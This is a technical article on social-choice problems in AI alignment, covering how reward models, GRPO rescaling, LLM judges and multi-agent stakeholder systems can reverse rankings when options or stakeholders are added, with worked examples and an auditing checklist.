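This would be a sensible way to measure quality if everyone had the same taste and sometimes made mistakes. When people disagree, the fitted rewards are a compromise, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* how it ranks the answers. If an answer wins more often in the data than its reward predicts, raising its reward improves the fit, so at the best fit every answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. If all answers face the same mix of opponents, a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards rank the answers by win rate. This is also the Borda order, because Borda points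 count the same wins. The match between predicted and actual win rates goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the ranking result for RLHF in 2024.

The Borda result is an approximation for real reward models. It requires enough data to show how often each answer beats each of the others, and it assumes that training can set every reward freely. A real reward model is a neural network that computes all its rewards from shared parameters, so adjusting one reward shifts others. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under such a restriction, the fitted model can violate even unanimity by ranking an answer below one that everybody likes less.

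### Red, blue and green

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* illustrates the result with five people and their favourite colours. Three of them prefer blue to red, so blue wins when those are the only options. With green added, two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the two who rank red first | 4 | 0 | 2 |
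| Points from the three who rank blue first | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 2 |

Red now wins, although everyone prefers red to green and nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. The paper counts only wins over other colours. Counting each colour's comparison with itself as a tie would add 2.5 points to every total without changing the order.

If people compare each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit puts red 0.31 above blue and green 1.24 below blue. It therefore predicts that people will choose red over blue 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Without green, the fit puts blue 0.41 above red.

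Red's lead also depends on how often green appears in the comparisons. If people compare red with blue more than twice as often as they compare either of them with green, blue gets the higher reward. If developers draw both answers in every pair at random from one pool, blue ranks first whenever green makes up less than a fifth of the pool. A language model usually writes the candidate answers, so how often it produces each one affects which ranks first.

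The ranking also depends on how developers record disagreement. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems keep only the majority's verdict on each pair before fitting the reward model. This produces the ranking given by Copeland's method instead of Borda's, so blue comes first whether or not green is included.

A trained reward model scores each answer separately, so removing one answer from the list cannot reorder the others. The ranking can, however, depend on which answers appear in the training comparisons, so a reversal appears only when someone changes those comparisons and retrains the model.

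*Jackpot!* tested the example on copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One copy became the reward model and another was trained to score well on it. For each of the 2,048 training comparisons, the researchers drew two different colours at random, then drew a simulated person and recorded which colour that person preferred. The trained model made the switch from blue to red described at the start. When the preferences formed a cycle that gave every colour an equal claim, it always answered green.

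This experiment was very different from training a production model. It used a single question with one-word answers, and its simulated people never made mistakes. Each pair of colours came up about 680 times in the three-colour data, whereas in practice people often compare newly written answers that appear in only one pair. The researchers also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model. Their result shows that the predicted reversal still occurs when a neural network is actually trained, but not how often it occurs in production reward models.

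When the penalty is on, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β*r*), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Small errors in the rewards can then change the answer probabilities greatly. If the original model was equally likely to answer red or blue and β is 10, the tuned model is 58 times as likely to answer blue as red when green is absent from the data, and 21 times as likely to answer red as blue when green is included.

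### Near-copies in the training data

Green counts as a clone of red because no one ranks blue between them. Training data for language models contain many closer copies, because a model asked the same question repeatedly tends to give the same few answers in different words. An exact copy can also cause a reversal if there are at least three distinct options.

Suppose people compare descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food. These figures are invented:

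| | Against romance | Against art | Against food | Average win rate | Average with a copy of the food answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | – | 60% | 55% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| Art | 40% | – | 70% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Food | 45% | 30% | – | 37.5% | 41.7% |

Art beats food more easily than romance does, so a second food answer puts art ahead of romance.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard fitting does not protect against such copies, and propose a weighted version that does. They represent each answer as a point in space using an embedding, a list of numbers that captures a text's meaning. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

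For instance, if answers sit at three corners of a square, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If someone adds a near-copy next to one of the 0.375 answers, the two copies share a weight of 0.42, and the other answers have 0.34 and 0.24. In the Paris example, romance would stay ahead if the two food answers split one share of the weight.

The guarantee is that if a new answer is close enough to an old one, the two get nearly equal rewards and none of the old rewards changes much. It assumes that people value similar answers similarly and that the data give the true win rate for every pair.

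To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard fitting, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art did after the researchers added near-copies. Under weighted fitting, the averages stayed roughly the same. The test used one prompt and simulated readers, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

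The drawback is that someone has to choose the embedding, the measure of distance and the boundaries of the space. As Halpern and colleagues note, the designer no longer has to find duplicates but must decide when two answers count as close. The weights also don't protect against a bad answer that is unlike the others, because an isolated answer gets a large weight whether or not anyone wants it.

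Even giving blue half the weight and red and green a quarter each wouldn't make blue win. Green would still be above the one-fifth threshold, so red would win. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because everyone prefers red to green, so people don't value the two alike. Switching to maximal lotteries wouldn't fully solve the problem of near-copies. Halpern and colleagues report that maximal lotteries ignore exact copies but can change when someone adds a near-copy, however close.

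### Two complaints about IIA

*RLHF and IIA* criticises reward learning for assuming IIA, while *Jackpot!* criticises it for violating IIA. The criticisms are compatible because they use "IIA" for different conditions, as an appendix to *Jackpot!* explains.

*RLHF and IIA* is about Luce's axiom, which concerns how one person, drawn at random, chooses. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two answers obeys the axiom because it makes each answer's probability proportional to e^*r*. *Jackpot!* is about the collective order that results from fitting rewards to many people's choices. It formally defines IIA in Arrow's pairwise form, but its experiment adds an option and so tests menu independence.

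The colour example shows how both complaints can be true. When the rewards are fitted to all three colours, the predicted ratio of red to blue choices is 1.36 to 1 whether or not green is on offer, as Luce's axiom requires. Refitting the rewards without green changes the ratio to 0.67 to 1, which puts blue above red in the collective ranking.

According to *RLHF and IIA*, assuming Luce's axiom does little harm when people compare two answers at a time and developers use the standard method, but it is riskier with longer lists. The researchers collected answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" from two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, which tended to be brief, and GPT-4, which gave more detail. Simulated people chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs correctly predicted about 70% of choices in new pairs. When the reward model was trained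 on lists of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy on new pairs fell below 50%, and it wrongly favored GPT-3.5.

The three GPT-4 answers split their 70%, so each got about 23%, less than the 30% that went to the single GPT-3.5 answer. A formula that obeys Luce's axiom can match those shares only by giving the GPT-3.5 answer a higher reward than each GPT-4 answer. Near-copies therefore hurt an answer when people pick a favourite from a list, though a slightly worse copy can help it when people compare pairs, as green helped red.

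Some other training methods have problems even when people compare only two responses at a time. Inclusive learning, for example, trains a language model so that its own probabilities match people's choices. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea to another, and there are 10 ways to word the popular idea and 100 ways to word the other. *RLHF and IIA* calculates that, with enough data, each wording of the popular idea becomes 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. The model then expresses the popular idea only 13% of the time, because the other idea has ten times as many wordings.

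### Dividing each reward by its spread

Pooled comparisons also hide how strongly people feel. Suppose two people give *x* a reward 2 points higher than *y*, and a third gives *y* a reward 10 points higher than *x*. If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, *x* wins about 59% of the comparisons and gets the higher pooled reward, although *y*'s total reward is 6 points higher. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the average reward from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Later work covered in the survey by Halpern and colleagues shows that collecting two linked comparisons from each person can reveal the mix of opinions under mild conditions.

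Another approach is to train a separate reward model for each group of people. Someone then has to combine the rewards, which again requires deciding how to rescale them.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, samples several answers to one prompt. For each answer, it adds up the rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. The result, called the answer's advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

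Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) found in *MO-GRPO* that when GRPO adds several rewards together, the one that varies most tends to dominate. They used GRPO to train a small Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward varied more, and 69% of the trained model's outputs weren't in Chinese. Their alternative, MO-GRPO, divides each reward by its standard deviation within the group before adding them, which cut that share to 6%.

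This division makes the sampled answers an option set. Ichihara and colleagues note that in a finite group, the correlation between each reward and the advantage depends on which answers are in the group. They did not test the effect of adding a single answer, but it follows from their formula. In this invented case, the group has three answers, P, Q and S, and then a fourth, T:

| | Accuracy | Readability | Advantage without T | Advantage with T |
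|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.59 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.41 | 1.22 |
| S | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1.93 | −1.24 |
| T | 0.6 | 0.0 | – | −1.57 |

T is dominated by both P and Q, but its very low readability widens the spread of the readability reward. Adding T lowers the effective weight of readability from 7.1 to 3.5 and raises that of accuracy from 6.1 to 7.1, so P overtakes Q. Ordinary GRPO would keep Q ahead with or without T, because it divides all the totals by the same number. MO-GRPO therefore prevents one reward from outweighing the others but loses menu independence within the group.

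A single swap has little effect, since training uses a great many groups and random sampling differences partly cancel out. Ichihara and colleagues tried groups of two, four and six answers on translation into Japanese, and the final accuracy and readability scores hardly changed. However, the effective weights can drift in one direction as the model learns. If the model stops writing unreadable answers, the spread of readability shrinks and each remaining difference counts for more. With only two answers in a group, the method counts how many rewards favor each one, as rescaling by range does.

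*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides each reward in the same way and then applies the developer's stated weights, so the effective weights still depend on the sampled answers. It also rescales the combined advantages across a larger batch, but this treats all answers alike and cannot change their order. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves the related consequence that two answers with the same weighted total of rewards can get different advantages. Liu and colleagues provide code for three training libraries. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a research model that answers questions by searching.

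Each reward in these studies represents a quality such as accuracy, not a stakeholder. If a developer trained a separate reward model for each stakeholder group and combined them this way, each group's weight would depend partly on which answers were sampled.

Fixed scales avoid this. Ichihara and colleagues also calculated each reward's average and spread once, on translation data from 2021, and used them throughout training. The results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO, and neither version sacrificed accuracy for readability. They concluded that each reward needs a reasonable scale, but that the scale doesn't have to be recalculated for every group. However, the averages and spreads differed in other translation data, and they warn that a scale taken from unsuitable data can make training unstable.

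## Language models that weigh stakeholders or options in one prompt

A developer can describe several people's wishes to a language model and ask how well a plan serves them all, instead of writing a formula. A language model that scores or ranks options or answers this way is called an LLM judge. Nobody can directly see how much weight the judge gives each stakeholder, and the weights may change from one call to the next, so people have to test whether two options keep their order.

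### One plan, many scores

Zheng and colleagues measured how consistently three LLM judges (Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) score travel plans for groups. They took five real travel requests, expanded each to groups of two, three, five and eight travellers, and prepared a good, a middling and a poor plan for every group, for a total of 60. They then reworded each plan in 55 ways without changing the itinerary or how well it met anyone's needs. Some versions paraphrased the text or turned paragraphs into lists, and others discussed the travellers in a different order. Each judge scored every version from 1 to 10, and scored the original wording five times to show how much its scores varied without rewording.

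| Travellers | Variance from rewording, good and middling plans | Variance from repeating the same text, good and middling plans | Variance from rewording, poor plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

For good and middling plans, the variance from rewording nearly doubled from groups of two to groups of eight, though it peaked at five. With eight travellers, a reworded plan's score typically lay about one point from the average. For poor plans, the variance fell. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these scores were so close to the bottom of the scale that they had little room to vary. That may be true of the larger groups, but it doesn't explain why poor plans for two travellers varied more than better ones.

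The judges also differed, with Gemini's variance on middling plans rising almost sevenfold, from 0.25 to 1.67, and Qwen's falling from 0.59 to 0.46. Each figure is based on only five plans. The larger groups also had different plans from the smaller ones, so the experiment doesn't show how adding one traveller changes a given plan's score.

The clearest example involves three people on a weekend trip from Xiamen to Fuzhou: a photographer who likes quiet places, someone who can't walk far, and someone in a hurry to see the popular sights. Changing only who came first in the discussion moved Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5. Gemini always gave identical text the same score, so the order alone caused the difference. DeepSeek's scores for five orderings ranged from 3.5 to 8.3, but its scores also varied when the text stayed the same, so some of that spread is noise.

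Framing also affects the choices language models make for a single person. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) found in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* that all 12 models they tested chose premium products more often when the prompt presented shopping as a pleasure rather than as a practical task.

### When drifting weights matter

To find out how much of the variance came from changing weights, Zheng and colleagues had Gemini report a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveller. They multiplied each traveller's weight by their score and added the results. Rewording a plan should not change anyone's weight, so they treated any difference from a traveller's average weight as drift.

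Write *e*ᵢ for the drift in traveller *i*'s weight and *u*ᵢ for that traveller's satisfaction. Drift changes the plan's score by

*e*₁*u*₁ + *e*₂*u*₂ + … + *e*ₙ*u*ₙ

The weights always add up to 1, so the drifts add up to 0. Subtracting the same number from every *u*ᵢ therefore leaves the sum unchanged. If that number is the travellers' average satisfaction, *ū*, the change becomes

*e*₁(*u*₁ − *ū*) + *e*₂(*u*₂ − *ū*) + … + *e*ₙ(*u*ₙ − *ū*)

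If a plan suits all the travellers equally well, every bracket is zero and drift has no effect on the score. The more unequally the plan suits them, the more drift can change the score.

For example, suppose one plan leaves two travellers with satisfaction scores of 8 and 4, and another gives both of them 6.2. The second plan scores 6.2 however the judge divides the weight between the travellers. With equal weights, the first plan scores 6 and ranks second. If the judge's weights drift to 0.6 and 0.4 when it reads the first plan, that plan's score rises to 6.4 and it ranks first.

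The typical size of the effect follows if every drift has the same variance *v* and every pair of drifts has the same covariance *c*. Because the drifts add up to 0, *nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*c* = 0, so *c* = −*v*/(*n* − 1). The brackets also add up to 0, which makes the variance of the change (*v* − *c*) times the sum of their squares:

variance = *v* × *n*/(*n* − 1) × [(*u*₁ − *ū*)² + … + (*u*ₙ − *ū*)²]

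A larger group does not always make the score less stable, because the average weight shrinks as the group grows. If every weight is about 1/*n* and drifts by a fixed percentage of itself, the variance is proportional to 1/(*n* − 1) for a given spread of satisfaction. In the travel data, the typical drift grew from 5% of a weight with two travellers to 11% with eight. This increase alone would not offset the smaller weights, so satisfaction probably also differed more within the larger groups.

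Drift accounted for only 2% to 7% of the variance in Gemini's scores. Most of the rest came from changes in the satisfaction scores themselves. But with eight travellers, drift typically moved a plan's score by 14% of the usual spread between versions, and by 38% or more in 5% of cases. In one plan for five people, whose satisfaction ranged from 1 to 8, drift lowered the score by 0.69 points. Shifts of this size can reverse the ranking of two plans with similar scores, though Zheng and colleagues did not count how often that happened.

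### DECOMPR: set the weights before reading the plans

Asking the judge many times and averaging would remove random drift, but the average would settle on whatever weights the judge tends to use, which nobody chose. Zheng and colleagues propose a different repair, DECOMPR, a research prototype that combines a fixed formula with learned parts:

1. Before it sees any plan, the system reads the request and the travellers' profiles, and gives each traveller a difficulty number. Strict requirements raise the number most, while milder preferences and clashes with other travellers count at a discount.
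2. It turns these numbers into weights with softmax, so people who are harder to please count for more.
3. For each plan, it scores each traveller's satisfaction separately. Software tools check facts and strict requirements, and a language model judges the milder preferences.
4. It multiplies each satisfaction score by the traveller's weight and adds the results.

The weights are based on the idea from bargaining theory that priority should go to whoever gives up most by joining the group. Measuring this loss directly would require an ideal solo plan for each person, so DECOMPR uses difficulty as a stand-in.

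In an example from Zheng and colleagues, traveller A has four strict requirements and two milder preferences, B has two milder preferences, and C has two of each. The difficulty numbers for A, B and C are 5, 1 and 3, and their weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. A plan with satisfaction scores of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80 for the three travellers scores 0.72 overall with equal weights but 0.55 with these weights, because A has the largest weight and is the least satisfied.

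The formula also rewards people for being demanding. If B declared two of their wishes to be strict requirements, in addition to the existing preferences, B's number would rise to 3 and B's weight would rise from 9% to 21%. The system would need a way to check whether a requirement is real.

The table compares how much rewording changed Gemini's scores for good and middling plans under different methods. The last three rows use the same satisfaction scores and differ only in their weights.

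| Scoring method | 2 travellers | 8 travellers |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Five quality criteria with fixed weights | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Checklist of yes-or-no items | 1.10 | 2.22 |
| Each traveller separately, judge sets weights | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Each traveller separately, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Each traveller separately, DECOMPR weights | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Fixed quality criteria were almost as steady as DECOMPR, but they don't determine whose needs count. If a judge gives a plan one score for meeting requirements, that score still depends on how much one traveller's unmet requirement matters relative to another's.

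Zheng and colleagues then used four of these scoring methods as rewards to train a language model that plans trips. They trained it with GRPO on 6,000 requests and tested it on 650 others.

| Reward used in training | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| DECOMPR | 7.07 | 49.82 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.42 |
| Five quality criteria | 6.31 | 46.61 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.23 |
| No GRPO training | 6.17 | 48.11 |

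Every reward raised utility, but only DECOMPR also raised fairness. Its fairness gain over a single overall score rose from 2.7% on easy tasks to 11.2% on hard ones, while its utility gain shrank from 11.2% to 5.8%. Zheng and colleagues report that DECOMPR's advantage grew with task difficulty, as their theory predicts, but this is true only of fairness. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed weights, because DECOMPR changed both the weights and how satisfaction was scored, and no training run changed only one of them.

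DECOMPR scores each plan without reference to the others, so adding a plan can't reorder the rest, except through noise in the satisfaction scores. The order can still change when a traveller joins, because the clash term can move weight from one existing traveller to another, as it did when Cy joined Ana and Ben.

### Adding an option to the list

The travel judges read one plan at a time. Many tools instead give a language model all the options at once and ask it to choose. Jev, a paid online service from TypeSafe, works this way. Its trained model takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option.

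In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested whether those probabilities depend on the list of options. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis and made 299,463 calls to one version of Jev. Jev had to sort short texts into categories, such as the 77 types of request in BANKING77, a collection of messages from bank customers. For each text, they gave Jev the correct label and the most plausible wrong one, then added a third label. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between the first two should stay the same.

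Jev often gives slightly different answers to identical calls, so a raw before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of the new option. Rajput and colleagues measured the natural logarithm of the odds and ran every list twice. Suppose the random error has variance *a* for the short list and *b* for the long one. The squared shift between the lists then averages the true squared shift plus *a* + *b*. Two runs of the same list differ by an amount whose square averages 2*a* or 2*b*, so half the sum of those two squares also averages *a* + *b*. Subtracting it leaves the true squared shift:

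corrected squared shift = (shift)² − [(repeat gap, long list)² + (repeat gap, short list)²]/2

If the log-odds move by 0.30 and the repeats differ by 0.20 and 0.10, the corrected square is 0.09 − 0.025 = 0.065, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.25. A single corrected square can be negative, so the method works only when averaged over many texts. Squaring prevents shifts in opposite directions from cancelling.

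The next table shows the typical corrected shift on BANKING77 and on CLINC150, a similar collection with 150 types of request. The shifts come from texts where both original labels had at least a 5% chance, about a quarter of the total. The last column covers all 1,000 BANKING77 texts.

| Added option | Shift, BANKING77 | Shift, CLINC150 | Top choice changed, BANKING77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news topic | 0.20 | 0.23 | 5.6% |
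| Random label from the same collection | 0.20 | 0.21 | 5.8% |
| Label similar to the correct one | 0.31 | 0.26 | 5.3% |
| Label similar to the wrong one | 0.32 | 0.24 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong one | 0.52 | 0.43 | 14.7% |

A shift of 0.3 turns a probability of 70% into about 63% or 76%, depending on its direction. The unrelated news topics got at most 0.1% of the probability, so nearly all the changes in the first row must be swaps between the two original labels. Repeating the same call changed the top choice only 1% of the time. The gap between that rate and the rates in the table is somewhat exaggerated, because the table counts a change under either of two orderings, so random changes were more likely to be counted.

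The paraphrase is a clone of the wrong label. Before Rajput and colleagues added it, the correct label had an average probability of 65.6% in the close cases. Under Luce's axiom, the addition would have cut that to about 49%. If the two wordings had instead split the wrong label's probability evenly, the correct label would have stayed at 65.6%. It fell to 64.0%, but the split was uneven, with 12.4% for the paraphrase and about 23.6% for the original wording. Jev therefore treated the two wordings as partial substitutes, and the copy mainly weakened the option it copied, as in the street example.

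Longer lists caused larger shifts. When the list was padded with unrelated options, the typical shift was 0.26 for four options, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. A shift of 1.02 turns a probability of 70% into 46% or 86%, depending on its direction. On average, the unrelated padding moved the odds against the correct label, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. When the padding used the collection's own labels first and unrelated ones only after those ran out, the typical shift at 255 options was 0.80.

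### Asking about each option separately

Rajput and colleagues also replaced the list with a separate yes-or-no question about each option. This almost removed the dependence on the list, with typical shifts of no more than 0.02, but choosing the option with the highest probability of "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than choosing from the list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3% with separate questions and 84.9% with the list. The questions could go in one call, because adding up to 128 unrelated questions changed Jev's average probabilities by less than 0.001.

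Kev-4B, a model that scores each option independently, shifted by only 0.01 to 0.03 when Rajput and colleagues added one option. On close cases, its accuracy fell from 75% with two options to 58% with 255, while Jev's fell from 73% to 63%. This comparison also suggests that reading the options together helps Jev find the right one but makes its odds depend on the list. The researchers inferred this from the outputs and did not inspect the model.

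Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, repeated the test on Laya, an open model that does the same job, using texts that another language model wrote and labelled. The raw score gap between the right answer and a fixed rival changed with every doubling of the list, usually in favour of the right answer. Khan and colleagues also had Laya compare the right answer with each rival in turn. Predictions based on those comparisons came within 4.7 points of its accuracy on the full list, but were off by 9 to 23 points on average for the right answer's probability. Menu independence failed directly in 22% to 38% of Laya's mistakes on the longest lists, where the right answer beat every rival one to one but lost when all of them appeared together.

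### From sorting texts to weighing interests

Differences between sorting texts and making stakeholder decisions limit what the Jev results can show. A bank message has a correct category, so Jev's probabilities express how likely each label is to be right, not how good an option is for anyone. Adding a label can also change what the existing labels mean. If "card stolen" joins a list that already has "card lost", the older label may reasonably become narrower, whereas a new street plan doesn't change the old plans. The 8.7-point loss has no direct counterpart in stakeholder decisions, because a choice between people's interests has no answer key. The rates at which Jev's top choice changed may also not hold for longer options or other models.

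Still, the basic problem applies to any model that reads the options together, because adding an option can change the scores of the others even when the new one has almost no chance of winning. A cut-off such as "approve anything above 70%" may then mean something different for each set of options. Scoring options separately stops each score from depending on the other options, for stakeholder plans as well as for text labels. DECOMPR goes further by scoring one traveller and one plan at a time.

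Evidence from choices with no correct answer suggests that a model's ranking of options is more stable than the strength of its preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. Adding a third investment with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The ranking of those two stayed relatively stable and might reverse only when the model was nearly indifferent. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the same kind of instability in answers to a survey about values, where removing a rarely chosen answer changed the balance among the others. Neither study involved several stakeholders, whose conflicting interests are likely to make near-indifference more common.

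### Agents that see one another's weights

Another design gives each stakeholder an agent, a copy of a language model prompted to represent that stakeholder's interests. The agents may then discuss the decision. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, tested a research prototype of this design on scheduling for invented clinics. Three copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, represented patients, doctors and the staff who run the schedule. Each agent rated the importance of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and doctors' overtime from 1 to 9.

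The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds. In one version they saw only each other's ratings, and in another they also exchanged short reasons and objections. The agents were prompted to stay faithful to their roles and not to change their ratings just to reach agreement. For comparison, a fixed rule moved each rating 35% of the way towards the group's average in every round, without calling the model again.

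Boresta and colleagues checked whether each agent still gave its own main concern more weight than the other two agents did. The patient agent's main concern was waiting, the doctor agent's was overtime and the scheduler agent's was idle time. Checking three agents in four situations gave 12 comparisons.

| Stage | Own concern clearly higher | Unclear | Own concern clearly lower |
|---|---|---|---|
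| Before revision | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After seeing ratings | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After seeing ratings and reasons | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After the fixed rule | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed rule brings ratings closer together without changing their order, so it necessarily kept all 12 differences. After the agents revised their own ratings, most of the differences disappeared or reversed. General agreement does not explain this change, because when the prompt described heavy overtime, the agents' weights ended up further apart than they began, though the differences no longer matched the agents' roles.

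The revisions also changed the decision. For a test session with seven patients, the agents' average weights for ordinary clinic conditions first led to a schedule with 86 minutes of waiting and no idle time or overtime. After the agents saw each other's ratings, their average weights for the same conditions led to 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime. The fixed rule kept the original schedule. These results come from one small model and one session, so they don't show how often discussion would change a real clinic's schedule.

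Boresta and colleagues did not add a fourth agent, but their results suggest that a new agent could reverse a ranking even if it favours neither option. Suppose the patients' agent prefers schedule P to Q by 0.30 and the doctors' agent prefers Q by 0.20. With equal weights, P leads by 0.05. Now add a third agent with no preference between the two. If no agent revises its ratings, P still leads by 0.033, in line with the general rule for an indifferent newcomer. But if the patients' agent reads the newcomer's ratings and softens its own preference to 0.15, Q leads by 0.017. The fixed rule would have kept P ahead because it leaves the group's average unchanged.

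Rank reversal can't arise this way if every agent submits its scores before seeing any other agent's. Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026) propose a similar method for recommendation systems in *Fair Agents*, but have not yet tested it. Each stakeholder's agent makes its own list without revealing its preferences to the others, and a voting rule such as Borda or ranked pairs merges the lists. Rank reversal could still occur in other ways. Under Borda, adding an option can reverse the order of two others, and a designer may split one stakeholder into several agents. The system may also call on an agent only when a request seems relevant to it, so two similar requests could go to different sets of stakeholders.

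The order of presentation can also affect how agents choose between whole options. In a second experiment, Boresta and colleagues showed agents pairs of plans for running an emergency department, each pair in both orders. An agent that ignored the order would pick the first plan half the time. Agents using a 9-billion-parameter model picked it in 86% to 90% of the test comparisons, and agents using a 27-billion-parameter model picked it in 69% to 82%. In 30 extra comparisons where one plan was better on both waiting time and opening hours, the smaller model chose the worse plan six times, always when the better one came second. The larger model made no such mistakes, but it still tended to choose the first plan when the plans had real trade-offs.

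## Testing a tool for rank reversal

An auditor can test any of these tools by changing one option or one stakeholder at a time, running the tool again and comparing the rankings. The last column of the table lists the tools for which the auditor can skip a step because the formula rules out the fault it tests for. The auditor should check the code before skipping it, because software may rescale or filter options in ways its description doesn't mention.

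| Step | What it detects | Who can skip it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the inputs, settings and version | Changes unrelated to the test | Nobody |
| 2. Record the ranking and its margins | Near-ties | Nobody |
| 3. Remove each losing option, then the winner | Scales, reference points or vote counts that depend on the option set | Tools that score each option on its own, such as the lung score |
| 4. Add a clone | Division by the sum, vector length or standard deviation; Borda counts | Tools that score each option on its own; weighted sums that divide by the range or the best score |
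| 5. Add a dominated option | Scales or reference points set by the worst option | Tools that score each option on its own; weighted sums that divide by the best score; maximal lotteries |
| 6. Rank the options pair by pair | Cycles, and pairs whose order depends on the rest of the list | Tools that score each option on its own |
| 7. Remove each stakeholder | Results that rest on one stakeholder; people who lose by taking part | Nobody |
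| 8. Add an indifferent stakeholder | Weight taken from one side only; lowest-score rules; weights that depend on conflict | Leximin; weighted sums that leave the old scales alone and shrink the old weights in proportion |
| 9. Duplicate one stakeholder and split another | Influence gained by registering twice or dividing a group | Nobody |

The auditor can also skip steps 7 to 9 for the lung score until OPTN next resets the score's weights, because nobody's opinions enter the calculation until then. For the other tools, the auditor should decide in advance what ought to happen at each step, as in the earlier table of required behaviour.

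### Freeze the tool and measure the margins

Freezing a tool that uses a fixed formula means saving its scores, weights and settings. A hosted model needs more care, because its provider can change it between runs. Rajput and colleagues tested one such model, Jev, in a study that cost $6.79. Before measuring anything, they fixed the texts, the added labels and the analysis code, and stored a digital fingerprint of each file. Every call specified one version of Jev, and the run was set to stop if a response came from any other version. They also shuffled the calls, so that a gradual change in the service couldn't affect one condition more than another, and repeated 15,000 of them at the end to check for drift.

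The auditor then records how far apart the options are. A lead in points is hard to interpret because every method has its own scale. The break-even weight, which is one stakeholder's share of the total weight at which two options tie, is easier to discuss. If *x* beats *y* by *a* for one stakeholder and loses by *b* for the other, and the first holds a share *w* of the weight, the options tie when *wa* = (1 − *w*)*b*, so the break-even weight is *b*/(*a* + *b*).

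The two stakeholders who earlier scored *x*, *y*, *w* and *z* show how an added option can move this threshold:

| Scale | Lead of *x* for stakeholder 1 | Lead of *y* for stakeholder 2 | Break-even weight for stakeholder 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0 to 20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 63.6% |
| Range, before *z* | 0.40 | 0.70 | 63.6% |
| Range, after *z* | 0.40 | 0.35 | 46.7% |

On the fixed scales, *y* leads until stakeholder 1 holds 63.6% of the weight. Rescaling by range doubles both leads, so the threshold stays the same. Adding *z*, which both stakeholders score at 0, then halves *y*'s lead with stakeholder 2 and lowers the threshold to 46.7%. The order flips exactly when stakeholder 1's weight is between the two thresholds, as it is when both stakeholders have 50%.

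With more stakeholders, the auditor can use step 7 to calculate a break-even weight for each one. Suppose one stakeholder is removed, their weight is split among the others in proportion to the others' own weights, and one option then leads its rival by *R*. If the removed stakeholder prefers the rival by *g*, the two options tie when that stakeholder holds a share *R*/(*R* + *g*) of the total weight.

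In the street-plan example, scores run on a fixed scale from 0 to 10 and the three groups have equal weights. Residents prefer B to A by 0.8, shopkeepers prefer A by 0.8 and bus riders prefer B by 0.1. Without the shopkeepers, B leads by an average of 0.45, so the shopkeepers' break-even weight is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.8) = 36%. They already hold 33.3%, and before the town debates the ranking, it should know that adding less than three percentage points to their weight would tie the two plans.

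### Change the options

Wang and Triantaphyllou proposed three criteria for an effective method:

1. If a worse option replaces one of the losers and the weights stay the same, the winner doesn't change. The untouched options also keep their order.
2. If the method ranks the options two at a time, the results contain no cycles.
3. The order that emerges from the pairs matches the order of the full list.

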